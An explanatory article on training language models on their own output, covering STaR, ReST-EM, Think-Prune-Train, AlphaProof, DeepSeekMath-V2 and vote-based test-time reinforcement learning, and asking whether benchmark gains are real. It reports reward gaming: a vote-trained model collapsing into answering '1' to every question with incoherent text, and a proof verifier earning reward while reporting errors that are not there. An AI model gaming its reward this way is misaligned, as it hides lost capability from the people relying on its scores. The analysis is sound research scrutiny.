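# Training language models on their own output: do the measured gains last beyond the benchmark?

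## What a self-generated data loop is and what its score measures

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given any stretch of text. It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers usually teach it a skill by training it further on examples that people wrote, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions. Good examples are expensive and scarce, so researchers have tried having the model write them. In a self-generated data loop, a model produces data, a filter selects some of it, developers train the model on the selection, and the process repeats with the resulting model. Each pass is a round, and the model before the first round is the base model. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented an early template for such loops, the Self-Taught Reasoner.

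Researchers usually report the outcome of a self-generated data loop as a rise in a test score. The meaning of that rise depends on how the loop works and what the test measures.

### One round, on one problem

Many of these loops train on GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues published in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic and comes with a worked solution that ends in a number. In one problem, which also appears in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The question is how many she sold altogether, and the answer is 72.

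The round begins with sampling. Since the model draws its tokens at random, the same question produces different answers on different tries. A setting known as the temperature controls how often the draws depart from the likeliest tokens. Suppose the model writes these four answers (invented here for illustration):

- Half of 48 is 24, and 48 + 24 = 72.
- Twice 48 is 96, and 48 + 96 = 144.
- Half of 48 is 24, so the answer is 24.
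- Half of 48 is 26, and 48 + 26 = 72.

The filter compares each solution's final number with 72 and keeps the first and last solutions. The last is wrong at both steps, but the errors happen to cancel. Cobbe and colleagues noted that in practice some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, which a check on the final number cannot catch.

Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the kept solutions more probable given the same problem. One problem makes little difference, but the loop trains on thousands together, and the model learns whatever the kept solutions have in common. That may be a way of working through the arithmetic or a habit of ending with the number in a form the filter can read. In the next round, the trained model answers again, and if training helped, more of its answers pass.

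A problem on which every sampled answer fails adds nothing to the round unless the designers intervene. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, for example, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 solutions for each of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems and added the human-written solution to the correct ones, so that every problem had at least one. Over four rounds, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, improved from 55.6% to 81.6% accuracy on the test problems.

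### Who writes, who checks, and how the model changes

Loops differ in where their problems come from. Pang and colleagues used the same human-written problems in every round. At the other extreme, in *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a slowly updated average of the model being trained writes new problems each round and checks its own data. The designers remove any problem that duplicates an earlier one.

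Self-generated data loops also differ in how they check answers. Some use an outside check that does not depend on the model's judgement, such as a known answer, a program interpreter that runs the code, or a proof checker. In self-labelling, the model's vote, confidence or judgement replaces the known answer. The loop might sample many answers and treat the most common as correct, or prompt the model to grade its own work. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies filter quality as a critical bottleneck for the whole approach, with a particular danger when one model both generates and judges the answers, because its systematic errors may pass the filter and grow.

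The remaining choice is how to update the model. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that this depends largely on the kind of signal the check provides.

Fine-tuning on kept answers requires only a pass-or-fail judgment of each answer. Developers discard the answers that fail and train the model to make the rest more probable, as they would with human-written solutions.

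Preference training needs pairs, in each of which one answer is better than the other. For a problem with a right answer w and a wrong answer l, the common method, direct preference optimization, increases the quantity

log [new(w) / old(w)] − log [new(l) / old(l)],

where new(·) and old(·) are the probabilities that the model assigns to an answer during the update and before it. The right answer has to gain on the wrong one. Nothing in the formula requires the right answer to become more probable in absolute terms, and Pang and colleagues found that under the standard method it often became less so. They therefore added a term that rewards the probability of the right answer directly. With data from the first round alone, fine-tuning on the kept answers gave 65.2% on GSM8K, standard preference training 61.8%, and their combination 73.1%. So two loops with the same problems and the same filter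 can report quite different gains.

Reinforcement learning attaches a numerical score, the reward, to each answer and adjusts the model so that its average reward goes up.

Another, smaller choice is where to start each round's training. Pang and colleagues continued from the previous round's model, while Zelikman and colleagues went back to the original model each time and used the latest one only to generate data.

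### Reinforcement learning as a loop with very short rounds

Reinforcement learning sounds like a different kind of procedure from filtering and fine-tuning, but the arithmetic is nearly the same. Give each sampled answer a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest reinforcement learning method, REINFORCE, moves the parameters in the direction

average over samples of r × ∇ log π(answer),

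where π(answer) is the probability that the model gives the answer and ∇ log π is the change in parameters that would raise it fastest. A wrong answer has r = 0 and drops out of the average. What is left is fine-tuning on the right answers, with multiplication by zero as the filter. Zelikman and colleagues had already described their method as an approximation to this kind of learning. *RL's Razor* (2025) contains a theorem to the same effect: with a right-or-wrong reward, this training is equivalent to alternating between rejecting wrong samples and fitting the model to the rest.

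Self-generated data loops differ from standard reinforcement learning in how often the model generates new samples. Standard reinforcement learning always samples from the latest version of the model, whereas *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) kept the sampling model fixed for a whole round. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made the interval adjustable, so that the model draws new samples once every S training steps. Setting S = 1 gives REINFORCE, and a large S gives the less frequent sampling used by Zelikman and by Singh.

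In each round, the model moves towards its own earlier distribution, reweighted by reward. If it gave probability 0.2 to one correct solution, 0.1 to another and 0.7 to wrong ones, the target probabilities for that round are 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

Wang and colleagues proved that, if the training steps are small enough, the procedure reaches the best policy for any fixed S after enough rounds. They also found that short rounds are not always faster. For a model that initially gives the best of three options a probability of only 1%, their bounds, ignoring constants, are on the order of 10,000 steps for S = 1 and several hundred for a well-chosen longer round. The proofs cover repeated choices from a short, fixed menu in which every option earns some positive reward. Training a language model with a right-or-wrong filter uses the same formula, but the setting is considerably different.

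Round length may matter more in practice than in theory. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves several equivalences between preference training on fresh samples and on a fixed dataset, then offers an explanation for why fresh samples still tend to do better. Many current methods also score each answer relative to the others for the same problem, which makes wrong answers less likely instead of ignoring them. The steps of the round are still the same, so evidence about reinforcement learning on a model's own samples is relevant to these loops in general.

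### What the tests consist of

The training set contains the problems the loop trains on. A held-out set contains problems that developers keep out of training, so that a model cannot succeed on them by having practised them. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. Pang and colleagues set aside another 1,000 of the training problems and used those, instead of the test problems, to decide when to stop each round. They then put the 1,000 back and retrained.

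A benchmark is a fixed, usually public set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing models. The items should be kept out of training data, but this is hard to guarantee once they are published. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 programming problems they wrote by hand, because the public code in its training data already contained solutions to many existing problems.

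The score itself is most often pass@1, the share of problems that a single sampled answer solves, on average. The companion measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, and counting the c right ones. For one problem,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that k randomly chosen answers are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

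If a model gives n = 10 answers to one problem and c = 3 are right, the formula for k = 1 gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible sets of five answers, of which C(7, 5) = 21 contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 gives 83%, but Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased, and its estimates tend to be too low. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the first formula requires the n answers to be independent draws from the model, and that n should be reasonably large relative to k.

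Two models with the same average score can differ in how many problems they can solve. A model that solves every problem on three tries in ten has a pass@1 of 30%, and so does a model that always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the others. With five tries, the first reaches about 83% by the formula above, while the second stays at 30%. The first model gives a loop much more to train on, since nearly every problem will supply some right answers.

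A fair comparison of two scores also requires the same number of tries per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the hand-written problems with one sample each and, without further training, 70.2% when it had 100 samples per problem and any success counted. Voting also raises scores. Pang and colleagues reported 88.7% for their final model when it took the most common of 32 answers, compared with 70.7% for the base model under the same vote, a gain of 18 points. Measured against the base model's single-answer score of 55.6%, the gain would have looked like 33 points.

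### What could lie behind a rise from 30% to 75%

Suppose that a loop lifts a model's pass@1 on a benchmark from 30% to 75%. These figures are an illustration and come from no particular study, though claims of this general size are common enough. Five things could produce the rise:

1. Noise or an unfair baseline. On a test of 30 questions, each question is worth more than three points, and a lucky run can flatter the trained model. Or the first figure may be too low, for instance because the base model often gave the right number in a form that the scoring program could not read.
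2. Leaked test items. The training data may contain the test questions or close copies of them, which is known as contamination, so that the model partly recalls answers it has seen. The rise should then shrink on a fresh test, whose items are of the trained kind but which no model in the study has met.
3. Sharpening. The base model could already reach the right answers on some of its tries, and the loop made those answers more likely without adding new ones. In that case pass@1 goes up while pass@k at large k stays about where it was, or falls.
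4. Skill confined to the trained task. The model really does solve more new problems of the kind it practised, and is no better at anything else.
5. Skill that transfers. The gain also appears on tasks that differ from those in the loop.

Researchers have long observed that pass@1 and pass@k can diverge. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on GSM8K's human-written solutions for 100 passes through the data. The share of test problems it solved on the first guess rose more or less steadily, while the share it solved within 100 guesses fell sharply. The training data did not come from a loop, so the result is not evidence about loops, but it shows that pass@1 can rise while the range of solutions shrinks.

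Several of the five can act at once. Sharpening can occur alongside either of the last two, because it concerns where a gain came from and they concern how far it extends. A model may become more reliable at something it could already do, and that reliability may or may not carry over to other tasks. The first three can also add up. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a loop might gain 150 because the model now writes its answers in a readable form, 50 because the questions had leaked, and 250 because the model now usually gives correct answers it used to reach only occasionally. Those 450 questions would account for the full rise from 30% to 75%.

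## Loops whose answers are checked from outside the model

When answers are checked from outside the model, it cannot turn a wrong answer into training data merely by being confident of it. But most outside checks look only at the final answer, not the working behind it, and this affects what the model learns. The earliest loops of this kind, from 2022 and 2023, ran on models that developers have since replaced, so their scores are out of date, though their designs are still in use.

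### STaR: learning from problems the model fails

To run STaR, Zelikman and colleagues needed a set of questions with known answers and a handful of worked examples. The examples went into the prompt to show the model what a step-by-step solution, or rationale, looks like. The model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Each round went like this:

1. The current model writes one rationale and one answer for every training question.
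2. If the answer matches the known one, the rationale goes into the training set.
3. If it does not, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt as a hint. When the new rationale ends in that answer, it goes into the training set too, with the hint deleted, as if the model had got there unaided.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on this set and start the next round with the result. They stop when accuracy levels off.

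Rationalization is their name for the retry with a hint. Without it, improvement ends once the model stops solving new questions.

The effect was clearest in addition, where the model had to add two numbers of up to five digits, writing out each column and carry. Before training, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with examples in the prompt. One round of training with rationalization raised that to 32%. Without rationalization, the model learned in stages and stayed poor at sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained on 10,000 sums with answers but no intermediate steps. When the researchers added longer sums at around the twentieth round, the model also solved many sums of nine and ten digits, lengths it had never trained on.

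The 13-point lead over the baseline combines the effects of the loop and the written working, because the baseline had neither. Zelikman and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on correct written-out working reached perfect accuracy on the kind of sums they had practised. So the arithmetic result shows that a model can produce its own working when nobody supplies any, but not that this working is better than the supplied kind.

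Their main test was CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer options each. It allowed a wider range of comparisons, including with two larger models, Google's LaMDA and OpenAI's GPT-3.

| Model and method | Training questions used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, prompted with examples, answer only | almost none | 20.9% |
| GPT-J, prompted with examples, with rationales | almost none | 36.6% |
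| LaMDA (137 billion parameters), prompted with examples, with rationales | almost none | 55.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers only | all | 60.0% |
| GPT-J after STaR, no retries with a hint | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-J after STaR, retries included | 86.7% | 72.5% |
| GPT-3 (about 30 times larger than GPT-J), fine-tuned on answers only | all | 73.0% |

STaR scored 35.9 points higher than prompted GPT-J, but only 12.5 points higher than GPT-J fine-tuned on the answers alone, without a loop. The smaller gain is a better estimate of what the rationales added. It may still be slightly too high, because the researchers ran the loop until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result, measured on the 1,221 development questions. They did not compare STaR with GPT-J fine-tuned on human-written rationales, although another group had collected some for this dataset.

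On GSM8K the gains were much smaller in absolute terms. Accuracy rose from 3.1% with prompting to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers only. The final training set covered only 28.7% of the training problems, and rationalization made little difference. A hint does not help much when the model cannot reason its way to the answer even after seeing it. The loop also needs a model that does better than chance at the start. It failed with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic.

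### ReST-EM: a reason to expect progress, and where it ran out

Singh and colleagues dropped the hints and instead sampled many solutions to each problem, so that a hard problem had more chances to yield a correct one. They called their method ReST-EM, after expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. Treating the loop as an instance of this procedure gives a reason why repeating rounds should help.

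For a given problem, let P(right) be the total probability that the model p gives to correct answers. Let q be any distribution that covers correct answers only. When the reward is simply right or wrong, the bound that Singh and colleagues derive comes down to

log P(right) ≥ −KL(q ‖ p),

where KL(q ‖ p), the sum of q × log(q / p) over all answers, measures how far the model is from q. The expectation step chooses the q that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. That turns out to be the familiar target of a round, the model's own distribution reweighted by reward. The maximization step holds q fixed and moves the model closer to it, by fine-tuning on the kept solutions.

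Take again a model that gives probability 0.2 to one correct solution, 0.1 to another and 0.7 to wrong ones. The best q is (2/3, 1/3, 0), both correct solutions have q / p = 10/3, and the bound equals −log(10/3), or log 0.3. The model's chance of being right is also 0.3, so after the expectation step the bound equals log P(right), and any training that raises the bound from there must also raise the chance of a right answer. With many problems, the guarantee holds for the average of log P(right) over the training problems only, provided that the steps are exact.

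Singh and colleagues ran the loop on PaLM 2, a family of Google models. They used 7,500 competition math problems from the MATH dataset, checking solutions against known answers, and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS, checking programs against test cases. They sampled 32 solutions for each math problem and 64 for each programming problem, then kept at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. They reported that test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.94 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.34 for the largest, and on APPS by 5.6 and 6.4 points.

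Accuracy on the training problems rose roughly linearly from round to round. Test accuracy on MATH improved only a little after the first round, and on APPS it fell in the second. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which the model gets better at the problems it trains on without getting better at new ones. APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH, which fits that explanation.

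The researchers also tested whether more than one round was needed. One round with three times as many sampled solutions per problem scored 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Repeated rounds therefore did better, but by 1.6 points at most. In another experiment, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly lower score than training on 2,000, which the researchers took as a sign that fine-tuning results vary from run to run. They lacked the resources to repeat the runs and measure this variation, so it is hard to know how far to trust the 1.6-point difference.

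Taking a vote over 64 answers from the base model gave 44.0% on MATH, higher than the trained model's 41.9% with a single answer. The same vote raised the trained model's score to 48.8%, so training still helped.

ReST-EM's evaluation tested the models on other benchmarks more extensively than most evaluations of its time. The model trained on MATH also improved on GSM8K over successive rounds. In programming, scores on both APPS and HumanEval (the hand-written problems that Chen and colleagues had used for Codex) dropped after the first round. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied tasks on which earlier models had done poorly, showed no major loss, and the MATH-trained model beat the base model when both wrote out their reasoning. Singh and colleagues also gave their largest MATH-trained model the 2023 Hungarian high-school final exam in mathematics and graded its work by hand with the examiners'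 rubric. It did better than every model in their comparison except GPT-4, while several specialised models with good GSM8K scores did badly. The exam is a useful check on whether gains are specific to a benchmark, but a comparison with other companies' models cannot show how much of the result came from the loop.

Like STaR, ReST-EM fine-tuned the original model in every round, which probably helped here. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the previous round's model instead, APPS scores were similar but HumanEval scores were substantially worse.

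### Think, Prune, Train: holding the dataset size constant

If a loop collects more correct solutions each round, a rising score might come from the larger dataset rather than from the model writing better solutions. Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, designed their loop to separate these two effects. In each round, the model writes ten solutions to every GSM8K training problem. They discard solutions with wrong answers, keep at most one correct solution per problem, and draw 2,000 of these for training, without reusing data from the previous round. Unlike Singh and colleagues, they train the latest model further instead of returning to the original.

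Gemma2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, started at 41.9% pass@1 and scored 52.5%, 56.0%, 56.9% and 57.6% after the four successive rounds. The 9-billion-parameter version rose from 66.4% to 81.1% after one round and 82.4% after three.

Every round used 2,000 examples and no solutions from a stronger model, so neither a growing training set nor a stronger model's help can explain the rise after the first round. Costello and colleagues also trained the small model for a single round on sets of different sizes, all written by the untrained model. Its score rose from 50.6% with 1,000 examples to 52.5% with 2,000 and 54.8% with 4,000, then fell to 51.6% with 6,000. More data of the same quality helped only up to a point, and no single round reached 57.6%.

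The control is incomplete because the model keeps what it learned in earlier rounds, even though each round replaces the data. By the end it has trained on 8,000 examples, more than any of the single-round models. Two-thirds of the total gain came in the first round. The last round added 0.7 points, which is three or four questions on a test of 500, while the single-round scores changed by more than three points between 4,000 and 6,000 examples for no obvious reason. There is decent evidence that a second round helps, but little that a third or fourth does.

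Costello and colleagues also ran the loop's first step without the filter. Training on 2,000 unfiltered solutions still raised pass@1 from 41.9% to 45.1%, so a little under a third of the first round's 10.6-point gain required no information about which answers were right. Some of this might have come from more regular formatting rather than better arithmetic, because the scoring rule required an exact match with the known answer, including its format. The filter made a larger difference when the model had 20 tries per problem. The model solved 76.0% of problems before training, 71.6% after training on unfiltered solutions, and 83.0% after training on filtered ones.

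Costello and colleagues took their 500 test questions from GSM8K's public test set, which had been online for about three years when Gemma 2 came out, so the model may have been trained on some of them before the loop began. Keeping the dataset size constant does not rule this out. The test also covers only grade-school word problems, so it can't show whether the model reasons better about anything else. Costello and colleagues also ran the method on competitive programming, where the small model rose from 0.90% to 1.14% and the larger one from 5.1% to 7.9%. But they trained on programming problems for that test, so it shows the method working in a second subject without testing whether gains in math transfer to programming.

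### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All three loops assume that rationales that lead to correct answers are better than those that do not, an assumption Zelikman and colleagues state openly. This is surely true on average, but there can be many exceptions. A model that picks at random among CommonsenseQA's five options is right 20% of the time, whatever rationale it writes first.

A rough calculation shows how many bad rationales could pass the filter. If prompted GPT-J, at 36.6% accuracy, works out some questions and guesses blindly on the rest, then it works out about 20.8% of them and guesses another 15.8% correctly (a fifth of the remaining 79.2%). In the first round, 43% of the rationales that pass the filter would then have nothing to do with their answers. With two options per question instead of five, lucky guesses would make up about two-thirds of the same model's training set.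 These numbers are only an illustration, since real guesses are not blind and real rationales are often partly right, but they explain why Zelikman and colleagues warned that yes-or-no questions would be hard for their method.

Zelikman and colleagues printed some rationales that reach the listed answer through faulty reasoning. One question asks what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel has run home. The model's rationale is that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer is a tree, which is correct. Another question asks where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The rationale supports the airport but ends with the listed answer, the train station. This second rationale came from a run in which the model saw hints during training, and it had apparently learned to copy the hinted answer regardless of its argument.

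Rationalization makes this failure more likely, because a model that already has the answer can attach almost any text to it. Singh and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments and got substantially more solutions with a correct answer and incorrect reasoning, which is one reason they left it out. Sampling at higher temperatures carries a similar risk. Zelikman and colleagues found that it produced more lucky answers and worse models, and that the written working eventually turned into nonsense and progress stalled. Singh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, one of the settings that had failed for GPT-J, but their loop worked. A larger share of a stronger model's correct solutions are probably sound, and a competition problem with a numerical answer is harder to get right by accident than a question with five options.

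Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales that GPT-J wrote before and after STaR training, using questions it had answered correctly both times. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the earlier one. This is mildly reassuring, but they also preferred the trained model's rationales to human-written ones, some of which were gibberish, so their rankings are weak evidence about whether the reasoning was sound.

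A test that grades only final answers cannot show whether a model's reasoning is sound, because it accepts correct answers reached by bad reasoning, as the filter does. Bad reasoning that happens to work on the training questions should fail more often on new ones, and a held-out score will expose it to that extent. But both the filter and the test count lucky guesses as correct.

The problem persisted as models improved. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with final-answer rewards could do extremely well in competitions with numerical answers and still frequently write invalid proofs. They also judged proofs poorly, often accepting ones with obvious flaws. A theorem may have no final number to check, so a filter has to assess the argument itself.

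### Checking the whole proof

The strictest way to check answers from outside the model is to have it write its proofs in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks every step, so a lucky guess gets no credit, and a proof that passes is certain to be valid for the statement as written.

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is a large loop with this kind of filter. According to a Japanese-language release from Nature Asia (2025), the system automatically translated 80 million mathematical statements into Lean, then learned to prove them through reinforcement learning. It therefore produced both the wording of the formal statements and their proofs, and Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) describes the training problems as "self-formulated". People supplied Lean and its rules, and each translation needed some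 mathematical content to start from. Even a mistranslated statement can be useful in training, since Lean can still check a proof of it and the model can learn from that proof. On a competition problem, however, the translation must be faithful.

*Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (Google DeepMind, July 2024) reported that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems from that month's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Nature Asia (2025), summarising the later article in *Nature*, equates the score with a silver medal and adds that the researchers acknowledge limitations on other forms of difficult problems. The result took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain.

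DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which no program can check with certainty. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a language model, the verifier, to score the proofs. They collected 17,503 problems from an online archive of contests and had an earlier model write proofs for them. Experts scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor gaps and 0 to one that was fundamentally flawed. The verifier received more reward the closer its score was to the expert's.

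This repeated the earlier problem in the verifier, because a right score, like a right answer, can come from wrong reasoning. The verifier could give a bad proof the correct low score, report errors that were not there, and still receive the full reward. Shao and colleagues trained another model on further expert judgements to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. When they included this model's ratings in the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the same model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

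The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Once the output has the required format, its reward is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score) × (quality of self-assessment).

A worthless proof that the model claims is perfect earns 0, because the accuracy of the self-score is 0. The same proof with an accurate account of its flaws earns 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The designers hoped this scoring would reward the model for finding and fixing errors before submitting a proof.

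The loop alternates between improving the verifier and improving the proof writer. As proofs become harder to mark, repeated runs of the two checking models produce new labels, which replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with expert judgement. By those rounds the loop had moved partly from outside checking to self-labelling, although its standards still came from human marks. People supplied the contest problems, the marking rules and the initial expert scores, while the models produced the proofs, the critiques and the later labels.

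Experts marked the proofs in the final tests. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025, and four plus part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. To get these results, the system began with 64 proofs per problem, ran 64 checks on each, and refined the best for up to 16 cycles.

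### What a new competition can establish

When a contest is held after training, the model cannot have memorised solutions to its problems, because nobody had yet published them. If Lean or an expert marker checks the proofs, a good score also cannot come from answer formatting or lucky final answers. Such a score therefore shows that the whole system, with its search and its computing budget, can prove new olympiad-type problems.

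This argument is strong for AlphaProof because Google DeepMind announced the result within days of the contest. It is weaker for DeepSeekMath-V2 because all three contests took place before the paper appeared in November 2025, and Shao and colleagues do not establish that the training data predates them. Expert marking cannot rule out memorization, since a memorized proof can be as valid as a new one.

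Even a fresh contest measures improvement poorly. It has only six problems, or twelve in the case of the Putnam, so one more success changes the result a good deal. It also provides no baseline. To attribute a medal to the loop, researchers would have to test the base model on the same problems, with the same number of attempts and the same checker. Shao and colleagues report contest results only for their final model. They also compare its single attempts on 91 other problems with those of models from OpenAI and Google. Their model scores higher in every category, but their own verifier assigned the scores, and the proof writer had been trained to score well with that verifier.

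## Loops in which the model supplies its own labels or problems

DeepSeekMath-V2 began with human grades and later replaced them with labels from its own checking models. Other loops have no answer key at any stage, and a few start without even a list of questions. Training without an answer key allows the use of questions whose answers nobody has collected, but it also removes the check that would expose an error the model makes consistently.

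### A vote in place of an answer key

The usual substitute for a known answer is a majority vote. The model answers each question many times, a program extracts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the label. The rest of the round runs as before.

The correct answer to the question about Natalia's clips is 72. As an illustration, suppose two models each answer it ten times, and each round moves a model halfway from its current behaviour to always giving the label.

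| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of 72 (correct) | 5 | 3 |
| Answers of 24 | 3 | 5 |
| Answers of 144 | 2 | 2 |
| Label from the vote | 72 | 24 |
| Chance of a correct answer before training | 50% | 30% |
| After one round | 75% | 15% |
| After two rounds | 87.5% | 7.5% |

Model B halves 48 but often fails to add the result, so the wrong answer wins the vote. In both models the average reward rises from 50% to 75% and then 87.5%, so the reward alone doesn't show that one of them is getting worse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows each round. The paper proposes restoring an outside check by using tools to verify the answers before the votes are counted.

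Drawing more answers makes a majority vote more accurate only if the right answer is already the most common one. When a question has only two plausible answers, a vote over five attempts is right 68% of the time if each attempt is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each attempt is right 40% of the time. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on complex problems the most common answer may be a systematic error. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a label only when agreement is strong, and otherwise using the samples to rule answers out. That should help when the vote is split, but the method would still accept a mistake the model makes nine times out of ten.

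A loop of this kind can improve the model overall if the correct answer is the most common one on enough of the questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field lacks a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable. Most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### Early gains, then one answer to every question

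The most informative of these experiments ran voting and true labels side by side. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 questions, and the vote over those answers supplied the labels for one reinforcement learning update. The researchers did this separately on three training sets:

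- MATH, with 12,000 competition problems
- DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, mostly from a training site for math competitions
- 919 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, for the years up to 2023

The held-out tests were the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and problems from the AMC, an easier contest in the same series. Each score was pass@1 averaged over 32 answers per problem.

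At its best, the vote-trained model scored about twice as high as the base model with every training set. When trained on MATH or the old AIME problems, it matched the peak scores of the model trained with true answers. When trained on DAPO, the two models improved at about the same rate at first, but the vote-trained model peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the other model's final performance. Its scores then collapsed on all three tests, while the model trained with true answers kept improving gradually. The same thing happened with MATH when the researchers trained for more than two passes through the data.

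After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model responded to every question with a few incoherent words followed by the final answer 1. The training objective rewards agreement, and always giving the same answer is one way to maximise it. If all 32 answers to a question are 1, the vote is unanimous and every answer earns full reward, whatever the question was. The records of the run fit this explanation, since the reward jumped at about the moment that test accuracy fell. The model's distribution also moved sharply away from the base model's.

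Here the model learned one way of answering that passed the filter on every question, and it lost mathematical ability, whereas Model B's trouble in the illustration was limited to a wrong answer to one question. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that hard training problems cause this sooner, because producing answers that agree is then much easier than solving the problems. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, showed a similar pattern, with stable scores after training on MATH, mixed results on the old AIME problems and a collapse on DAPO.

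One of the three remedies the researchers tried was to stop training early. Scores on the different tests peaked at nearly the same step, so a validation set of 1% of DAPO, or roughly 174 problems with known answers, was enough to find a good stopping point. This works well, but someone has to supply the labels.

Another approach was to take all the labels from the base model's votes before training and never update them. Training was then much more stable, and performance was comparable. One argument for repeated rounds is that a better model will produce better labels, which will improve the model further. If labels from the base model do about as well, this mechanism can't have contributed much here.

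The last remedy was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO. The researchers chose this third in two ways, by how often the base model was right and by how strongly its answers agreed with each other. Only the first method requires an answer key. With either selection, the model went through the data three times without collapsing and reached scores comparable to those from training on all of DAPO with true labels. But the reward quickly settled at around 0.9, which left little for the model to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues say longer training could still cause a collapse.

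Training on the votes initially worked as well as training on true labels, perhaps because the votes were accurate enough to replace the answer key, or perhaps because the early gains did not depend much on accurate labels. The second explanation is a serious possibility, since even random rewards have raised scores for models in this family.

### Training on the test questions themselves

A loop that needs no answers can also train a model on the test questions, as Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately did in *TTRL*. In their method, test-time reinforcement learning, the model trains on a benchmark's own questions, using votes rather than the true answers as labels, and the researchers then report its score on those same questions. This is reasonable for someone who has a fixed batch of questions and wants the best answers to them. But the score is not a held-out score, so a rise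 in it is weaker evidence of how the model would do on other questions.

For each question, the model generated 64 answers for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The number of passes depended on the benchmark's size, from 10 for the 500 questions of MATH-500 to 80 for the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Besides the mathematics tests, Zuo and colleagues used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

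| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before | After | Llama-3.1-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% | 23.3% | 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| GPQA | 29.1% | 27.7% | 30.8% | 34.1% |

The work's headline result is a 211% improvement on AIME 2024, from 12.9% to 40.2%. The test has 30 questions, so this is about eight more correct answers. The same model lost 1.4 points on GPQA, although it had trained on the GPQA questions too. Gains varied widely between models, and one Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

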